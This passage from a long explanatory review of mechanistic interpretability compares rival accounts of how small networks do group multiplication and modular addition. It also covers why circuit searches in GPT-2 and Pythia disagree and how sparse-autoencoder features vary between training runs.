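| Leave every card alone | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
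| Swap 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | −1 | 0 |

The number of shared cosets is always the trace of the triangle's 2 × 2 matrix plus one. A shuffle of three cards also has a 3 × 3 matrix, whose trace is the number of cards that stay where they are. This matrix splits into the 2 × 2 matrix and a part that never changes, which adds 1 to the trace. Scores that rise with the 2 × 2 matrix's trace therefore also rise with the number of shared cosets, so the correlation between scores and traces could not favour either account. Stander and colleagues made this argument in general form.

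The same applies to the finding that the weights concentrate on a few representations, since a function that is constant on cosets can also concentrate on a few. But S₅ has 156 subgroups and only seven *irreducible* representations (those that do not split into smaller ones), so cosets and representations cannot pair off one to one, and the two accounts are not simply translations of each other.

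### The corners of a triangle

Neither account explains where values such as 0, 1 and −1 come from. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found the answer in the weights. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.)

For three cards, the values are the heights of the triangle's corners. If the triangle is turned so that corner 1 is level with the centre, corner 2 is above it and corner 3 is equally far below, the heights are 0, 1 and −1 on a suitable scale. A shuffle only rearranges the corners. Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that a representation rearranges in this way a *ρ-set*. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space.

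The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, including pairs in which they are the same. The neuron's contribution to the score of candidate z is

−(b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(a · ρ(x⁻¹)b − a · ρ(y)b′),

where a is the direction in which the network measures height. The ReLU compares two heights, exactly as in the coset account. The factor in front lowers the score of candidates that move b′ to b.

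Three cards need nine such neurons. In the example, their contributions add up to 2 for the right answer, 0.5 for two of the wrong answers and −1 for the other three. Any other pair of shuffles produces the same six scores, assigned to different answers, so the right answer always leads by 1.5.

Chughtai and colleagues correctly reported that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one representation's matrices. Stander and colleagues were also correct that the weights for x and y are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must come from a ρ-set. The two observations, which had looked like evidence for competing algorithms, therefore describe a single structure.

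Each team also missed something. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply anything. In the ρ-set account, many comparisons of heights combine to produce the multiplication. Stander and colleagues did not say which values the cosets should have. Many choices give zero when the places match, but some of these also give nearly zero when the places differ, and a network that used them would perform badly. Cosets alone also could not explain why each neuron draws on a single representation. Their claim that the weights did not contain the matrices "anywhere" was too strong, because the weights are built from the matrices' entries.

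The new account also explains a puzzling result in the older data. S₅ has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the representation learned more often and ten for the other. A complete set of pairs therefore takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second, and the networks that Wu and colleagues trained had only 128. Across all the representations, the order of how often networks learned them matches the size of the smallest ρ-set, but not the size of the matrices.

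### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by intervening on their networks, and the results matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of these numbers under addition has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so a network trained on it can't be using the coset algorithm.

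| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lists for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The effects were in the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues had considered the last effect especially informative, because replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. Wu and colleagues explain this more simply. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |t| instead therefore roughly doubles the activations, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already right more confident. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported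 it only weakly.

To get stronger evidence, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, a method that one of them, Jason Gross, had developed with others. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program called a *verifier* takes the network and an explanation of it, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy, as a percentage. This bound must hold even if the explanation is false.

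The verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the ideal network.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and ideal networks' scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the questions for which the lead is larger than this limit.

With three cards, the ideal network's lead is 1.5 on every question, so the verifier only has to calculate it once. If the differences between the ideal and real networks could reduce the lead by at most 1, the real one must be right. If they could reduce it by 2, the verifier can guarantee nothing, although the real network may still be right. A false explanation would usually produce an ideal network too unlike the real one for the verifier to guarantee anything.

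Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying all 14,400 questions took 2.20 seconds per network on average, and the ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds, about three times faster. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but few networks were near it, because the verifier tended to guarantee either almost everything or nothing.

A verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues report that they could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, though of the two, they describe a verifier only for the coset explanation. The matrix explanation does not explain the ReLU step, so it gives a verifier little to build an ideal network from.

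A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. The guarantee depends on how someone turns the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have used worst-case assumptions more often than necessary. All 100 networks also had the properties that the two earlier teams described.

The low guarantees were also evidence about the ρ-set account. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from it. In some of these, the neurons did not share one direction for measuring height, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The guarantees for the remaining 55% averaged 91.7%. The account did worse on A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five things, where 78% of the networks departed from it. The 0.75 seconds also do not include the time needed to find the explanation, so the speed advantage is smaller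 than it looks.

The first dispute therefore ended with a more complete account, at least for about half of the S₅ networks. That account came from studying the relations between neurons' weights, and compact proofs showed that it explains nearly all of those networks' accuracy.

### One sum by the Clock and by the Pizza

The numbers on a clock face also form a group. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The matrices for this group are rotations, and multiplying two of them adds their angles. Nanda and others had already found this kind of algorithm in a small transformer, and Chughtai and colleagues treated it as a special case of their own algorithm.

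In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the *Clock* and described an alternative. Both algorithms place each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa). For addition modulo n, w is 2πk/n, where the *frequency* k is how many times the numbers 0 to n − 1 go around the circle. On an ordinary clock, k is 1 and w is 30 degrees.

Take 8 + 5, which should give 1. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.50, −0.87), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.50). The Clock adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

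- cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = 0.87
- sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30 degrees, where the 1 is. The score of each candidate c is

cos w(a + b − c),

so 1 scores 1.00 and its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87.

The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of 8 and 5 is (−0.68, −0.18), which lies inside the circle at 195 degrees, halfway between the two numbers. Doubling that angle gives 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees. A network can do the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The new first coordinate is 0.68 − 0.18 = 0.50, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives a second coordinate of 0.26. The point (0.50, 0.26) is at 27 degrees, and the nearest number is again 1.

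The Pizza's scores are approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the clock. It is 0.71 for 8 and 5, and zero for numbers on opposite sides, such as 8 and 2. The positions of 8 and 2 average to the centre of the circle, as do those of 7 and 1, so the Pizza can't distinguish 8 + 2 from 7 + 1.

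Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some nearly are. A network can compensate for these nearly opposite pairs by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. One of their networks was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

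### Two networks, not two accounts of one

The Clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity from a by one from b, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The Pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they held constant. They concluded that the ordinary transformer used the Clock and the other used the Pizza.

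Two measurements supported them. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the score of the right answer depends mainly on a − b, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. *Gradient symmetry* measures whether small changes to a's position and to b's have the same effect on the scores. They should in the Pizza, but generally not in the Clock. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. When the researchers trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention, the measurements changed abruptly at a certain proportion.

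So the Clock and the Pizza were accounts of different networks. Both could be true, like explanations of two different wings, and the question of theoretical equivalence didn't arise. But the claim that ordinary attention leads to the Clock could still be wrong.

### An algorithm general enough for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem breaks a sum into smaller ones. For example, the sum of 8 and 12 modulo 15 can be found from their sum modulo 3, which is 2, and their sum modulo 5, which is 0. The answer is 5, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the only number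 in both cosets.

This does not work for 59, which is prime. But a neuron can respond to an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that all produce nearly the same response. Suppose a neuron's response to a is cos(2π × 17a/59). Adding 7 to a moves the wave through two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. So the response is 1.00 at 0, 0.99 at 7 and 0.98 at 14, but −0.24 at 1. Neurons with this frequency narrow the answer down to numbers that are a few steps of 7 apart. Neurons with another frequency use a different step, and only the right answer fits all the frequencies well.

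McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If each frequency contributes a cosine of height 1, their formula gives four random frequencies at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other in addition modulo 59. With a modulus of 5,900, eight frequencies have the same chance of producing a lead of more than 0.8. In the networks they trained, with and without attention, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

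That result gives the account real content, because we wouldn't expect a network that memorised its answers to follow the curve. But the account is consistent with both the Clock and the Pizza, which McCracken and colleagues present as ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm. It is more general than either, roughly as "the network sorts the list" is more general than "the network sorts the list from largest to smallest".

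### The same disc in both networks

In a second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the constant and ordinary networks also carry out the algorithm in the same way.

They start from the form that earlier work had found for most neurons in the first layer after attention. Before the ReLU, such a neuron calculates

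cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where the *phases* φ and φ′ determine which a and which b it responds to most. If the two phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron with that frequency is then a mixture of the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average. Plotting all the pairs (a, b) by these two sums gives a filled disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four quantities, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock would put all pairs with the same total at one point on a circle, a pattern that neurons of this form can't produce.

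Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples, one of the Pizza and one of the Clock. In each network, they looked for the few quantities that best summarised all the neurons sharing a frequency. Two quantities explained more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and plotting them showed the same disc in both. In the supposed Clock network, the neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which had been the distinguishing feature of the Pizza.

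They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs: the two kinds of transformer and two simpler networks without attention. One of the simpler designs added the positions of a and b before passing them to its neurons, and the other kept them separate. Phases were equal or nearly equal in the design that added the positions and in most neurons of both transformers. The design that kept the positions separate had widely scattered phases and produced the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

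The two transformers do differ, however. Some neurons in the ordinary one also contain a term that depends on a + b, as the Clock's would, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this as a sign that attention contributes some weak multiplication. The two designs' results overlapped on both of Zhong and colleagues' measurements, but their gradient symmetry differed considerably. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify that difference as "very strong", which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the transformers are very close under all metrics.

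This dispute ended mainly in a correction. The Pizza still describes networks with constant attention, but the claim that ordinary attention produces the Clock did not hold up. The best evidence against that claim is the disc in the released Clock network, because Zhong and colleagues had themselves presented that network as a Clock. They had relied largely on how scores and gradients varied, and those patterns can have more than one cause.

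*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) clarifies that last problem by proving that ReLU neurons with independent phases add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over the phases removes the dependence on a − b and leaves a multiple of cos w(a + b − c), which is the Clock's formula. A network can therefore produce the Clock's scores without the Clock's multiplication. The simple networks that kept a and b separate fit this description. They had no attention, but they still had the high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetry that Zhong and colleagues associated with the Clock.

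*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which is not a direct reply to either side, reports a search that found no Pizza in networks that add modulo 31. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. So the Pizza is not universal, but scores like these fit the torus as well as they fit the Clock. The researchers also built artificial sets of scores from each algorithm and found that either algorithm's formulas explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. Someone would have to look at the neurons' phases to find out which algorithm produced the scores.

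## Fourth check: vary the conditions in language models

Researchers settled the disputes about group multiplication and modular addition by working out formulas for the neurons. Language models are too large for that, so researchers usually use a program to search for the circuit behind a behaviour. A second search of the same model often returns a different circuit that works about as well, as happened in the tiny XOR networks.

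Three studies reached different conclusions about the circuits used to explain language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined how models copy words and concluded that differently wired circuits carried out the same computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a model can have several mechanisms for one task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) concluded that the circuits depend so much on the analyst's choices that regulators could not rely on them.

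| | Models | Task | What changed between searches | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Copying a sequence | How common the words were | 75 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 Small | Naming the recipient, and eight others | Random seed, and a penalty for reusing edges | 20 per task and method |
| Mahale | GPT-2 Small | Naming the recipient | Seven choices in the analysis | 7,561, of which 3,218 distinct |

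In the copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. The words don't form a sentence, so their meaning doesn't help. In the other main task, the one with John and Mary, the model has to name the recipient. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time.

All three studies treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects a component to a later one that uses its output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges on the usual count, and the largest Pythia model in the copying study has 80,581. A search selects some of these edges, which form the circuit. To compare two circuits, researchers divide the number of shared edges by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, overlap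 by 50/150, or 33%.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They drew three samples of words for each condition and searched each of the five models for a circuit for each sample.

Their search program, ACDC, tests edges one at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, which has random words where the first five words should repeat. If the model's output hardly changes, the program drops the edge.

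In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, while circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by only 38.5%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore had nothing to do with word frequency. Someone who compared just one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily miss this and conclude that the model copies them in different ways.

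To test what the differing edges do, the researchers then started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

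Across the five models, the advantage on the home band was 1.6 to 2.9 points. It vanished when the researchers set removed edges to zero instead of replacing them with values from spoiled prompts. That is weak evidence against specialisation, because the three largest models could barely copy under zero ablation.

The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. But the edges found in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. So the claim of a shared core depends on counting edges that some of the circuits lack. Counting them is reasonable if the model has interchangeable connections and the search keeps a different one each time.

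Removing a circuit from the full model reduced copying accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to less than 0.5% in the rest. In the largest model, the circuits contained about 3% of the edges. A model with a second, fully independent way to copy should still have been able to copy after the circuit was removed.

The team also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the researchers report this for the layer where swaps worked best, which in the largest model was layer 21 of 24. The model may already have computed its answer by then, and a swap would transfer that answer regardless of the steps that produced it. The result shows that late layers represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it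 is weaker evidence of how the model computes the answer.

### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten transformers learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers ruined copying but spared the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP layers there had the opposite effect.

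The circuit tests found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate parts, but they could miss a subtler difference in an ordinary language model. This is especially so because ACDC keeps or drops an edge for all word positions at once, so two bands that use the same edge at different positions could seem to share a mechanism.

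A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave similar results. Edges specific to one band were 94% to 99% as useful on other bands. In the copying task, the four larger models had bigger circuits for rare words than for common ones, but this pattern did not recur in the agreement task.

The study also exposed a problem with a common way of scoring circuits. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the search selects only one of those edges. A strict, *edge-level* test keeps only that edge, while a looser, *source-level* test keeps all 50. In the largest model, the core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% under the strict test and about 97% under the looser one. If two researchers both use the looser test, their circuits may match the model's outputs mainly because the test restores the edges they left out.

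### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different circuits. Their program first finds one circuit, then searches again with a penalty for every edge it reuses. Each circuit has to do the task alone, with all other edges set to zero. They call such a circuit a *sheaf*. The program also favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail.

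For the task with John and Mary, it found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, where chance alone would give about 46. The heads and layers they used overlapped by 64%, so the circuits mostly connected the same parts in different ways. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate.

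Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are present and active when the model runs normally. But they ran each circuit with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, which never happens in normal use. A circuit's success under that condition doesn't show that the full model works the same way.

Several of their own results support this objection. They ran ACDC repeatedly with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested attention heads. When they replaced removed edges with activations from other prompts, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them (29%). When they used zeros instead, 302 of 6,951 did (4%), and the average circuit was six times as large. Much of the variety therefore comes from using zeros.

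The removal test supports the same conclusion. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. The second circuit must either need the 96 edges it shares with the first or work only when the rest of the model is switched off. Either way, it is not an independent second route that the model could use as it stands.

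Circuits with low overlap can also share a small core of edges. When Chen and colleagues kept only the edges that many of their circuits had in common, 11 edges were enough for over 90% accuracy. They narrowed these down to three, which still reached 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to an attention head in layer 10, then to the output.

The chain supplies the head's values but not its queries or keys. With those inputs at zero, every token gets the same attention score, so the head attends equally to all of them. John's name appears twice in the prompt and Mary's once. If the head lowers the output scores of the names it attends to, it will lower John's more, and the circuit will answer "Mary" because her name appears less often. In the full model, the head can use its queries and keys to attend to particular words. The three-edge circuit may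 therefore work by a different mechanism, even though it uses the same components.

The full model doesn't depend on this chain either, since cutting any one of the three edges leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more. Cutting two lowers it to about 31%, well below chance. A second cut in a chain that is already broken should not matter so much, so probably either the edges also serve other functions or the zeros disturb later layers.

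Chen and colleagues deny that the three edges are an essential core. They split the prompts by the order of the names and, for each order, found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. But when the order never changes, the right answer is always the first name, or always the second. A circuit could then choose the name by position, which is easier than working out which name occurs twice.

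They also argue mathematically that such pairs should be expected. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output scores, different sets of edges can have the same total, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do. A large model has so many possible sets that near ties are unavoidable, at least when the sets have to match on only a limited number of outputs. The argument assumes that the remaining edges still contribute the same amounts when 96% of edges are at zero, which is doubtful. It also proves only that two circuits match each other, and Chen and colleagues assume that the circuits match the full model too.

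A stricter test of a circuit leaves fewer alternatives. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when circuits had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### One model, thousands of analyses

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documents that explain, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation.

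The study varied the search objective, the ablation method, the source of corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed in every run, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

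Two settings picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the settings, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. The measure of success mattered more than any other single choice, but two settings with the same measure still gave different claims 59.4% of the time.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the edges in the model. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same claim, and the counts imply that it was "early layers, distributed". These circuits make up 87% of the settings that led to that claim. The size difference also lowers the measured overlap between circuits. Mahale reports that the median pair overlapped by only 4%, but a 10-edge circuit contained entirely in a 10,000-edge circuit would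 overlap with it by just 0.1%.

Mahale therefore removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size. The share of pairs that disagreed fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches did better than chance, but disagreement in more than a quarter of pairs is still a serious problem for a legal document.

Mahale's view that claims about early and late layers contradict each other seems too strong. The three-edge chain in GPT-2 Small runs through the first layer and layer 10, so a mechanism may need both. Whether most of a circuit's parts are early or late can then depend on how many supporting edges the search keeps.

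### A criterion for filing

Mahale proposes that whoever files an explanation should first list the analysis settings that a competent analyst could defend, and publish the code that turns circuits into claims. They should then run all the settings and calculate π\*, the share that gives the most common claim. The explanation is fit to file at a tolerance of α if

π\* ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the settings would have to agree. Agreement was 41.1% for the claims about GPT-2 Small, which would fail even with a tolerance of 20%. A simpler version for members of the public, with only two possible claims, reached 72.9% and would also fail at 20%.

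This criterion is attractive because regulators wouldn't have to decide which setting is correct. But in Mahale's data, circuits of 5,000 edges or more agreed perfectly, and so did random circuits of that size, because such large circuits touch nearly every part of the model. An explanation based only on them would pass without containing any information about the mechanism. Regulators could guard against this by requiring the claim to be more stable than claims from random circuits of equal size.

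They would also need a rule for settings that produce no circuit. Mahale leaves these settings out of π\*. Counting them against the claim would lower its share from 41.1% to 19.6%.

The figures come from one small model and one task. Mahale planned a repeat on Pythia-160m and fixed in advance what would count as a replication, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. Larger models have more components, which could make the claims either more or less stable.

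### Why the first and third studies disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues see one mechanism behind many circuits. Mahale rejects that reading for GPT-2 Small because the circuits do not succeed on the same examples. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would agree on about 59.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

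κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance.

In the copying study, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but these figures are not corrected for chance. Circuits in the largest model were 88% accurate on average, so two with unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples. In the model where circuits were most accurate, at 96%, they would agree on 92%. These estimates are rough because they use averages, but the copying circuits may be no more alike in their mistakes than Mahale's.

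Unrelated mistakes are also poor evidence of different mechanisms. GPT-2 Small gets nearly all of these prompts right, so most of a circuit's mistakes come from cutting it out of the model, and they may depend on which supporting edges the search happened to drop. Mahale's smallest circuits were only 51% accurate. If that means choosing the right one of two names, they were close to guessing, and there is no reason to expect their mistakes to match. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even at circuit sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so poor accuracy doesn't fully explain the lack of agreement.

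The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method. The random seed in Mahale's study determined which prompts the search used, so changing it is the closest match to drawing fresh samples in the copying study. Fixing the seed reduced disagreement between claims by only 0.1 percentage points. The results are compatible because new prompts may change a circuit's edges without changing much that matters, while a new method can change what an analyst says about the model.

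For copying, the evidence favours one mechanism with some optional or interchangeable connections. For naming the recipient, it remains unclear whether the circuits reflect one mechanism or several. An experiment that Bayat Makou and colleagues identify as missing, the targeted ablation of several circuits, could help with both. It would start with two accurate circuits of similar size and remove different parts of them from the full model:

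| Edges removed | One mechanism with optional extras | Two independent mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Those in both circuits | Model fails | Model works |
| Those only in the first | Model works | Model works |
| Those only in the second | Model works | Model works |
| Those in just one circuit, from both at once | Model works | Model fails |

If the model fails in both the first and the last row, the circuits probably share some steps and have interchangeable connections for others. Researchers could then use interchange interventions to check whether those connections carry the same information. Removing a whole circuit has already stopped the model from copying, and from naming the recipient in Chen and colleagues' test, which counts against fully independent mechanisms. Nobody has reported removing only the parts that differ. To avoid the go-kart problem, researchers should replace the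 removed edges with activations from other prompts instead of zeros, and repeat the test with circuits from several of Mahale's settings.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The same problem arises when researchers describe a model's activations instead of its wiring. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations h at one point in the model as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, zᵢ is its strength on the current token, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to h with only a few strengths above zero. Researchers call each direction with its strength a *feature*, and the full set a *dictionary*. They then look for a meaning, such as "percentage signs", in the texts that activate each feature.

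Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions, which detect the feature, and the decoder directions, which add it back. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30% of them on Llama 3 8B, and those with about 33,000 features shared 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

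Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it. Even after nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had not appeared in any other dictionary. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer one used for these figures.

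In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to look more closely at what changes between runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The higher figure is partly due to a smaller dictionary and a looser definition of a match.

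The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. As a group, they occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore suggest that the runs often produce different axes for the same space, as two maps can use different grids. If so, many of the differences between the dictionaries are a matter of description. But the region covers about 60% of the available dimensions, so sharing it is a fairly weak form of agreement.

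### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary's reconstruction improved, the feature had added information it lacked, and if the reconstruction got worse, the feature had duplicated information already there. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

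The larger dictionaries had a different fault, in that many of their features were combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues found this by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They use coloured shapes to explain how this can happen. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a single feature for "blue square". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger one needs only one active feature at a time, and training rewards that. The two are equivalent descriptions of the activations, because the direction for "blue square" is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". They become rival explanations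 if one researcher claims that later layers respond to blueness on its own and another that they respond only to the combination. An experimenter could test this by changing the colour in the activations and leaving the shape alone.

More recent work offers more hope of finding one correct set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sums of a few basic features, which occur in every combination and in freely varying amounts. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per text. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many active features for some texts.

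This rules out the "blue square" dictionary only if the properties vary in amount. A single "blue square" feature always adds blue and square in the same proportion, so it can't represent a shape that is strongly blue and only slightly square. In the coloured-shape example, each property is either present or absent, so the combined feature works. Which case is closer to a real language model is an empirical question.

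Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had about 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest, as the theory predicted.

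These results make it harder to dismiss features as products of the method. They are consistent with the low overlap between seeds, because a small dictionary mostly contains common features, while a large one has many rare features that may still vary between seeds. The theory requires researchers to choose a suitable number of active features, and embedding models may not behave like the inner layers of a model that writes text.

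### Reporting an explanation when alternatives remain

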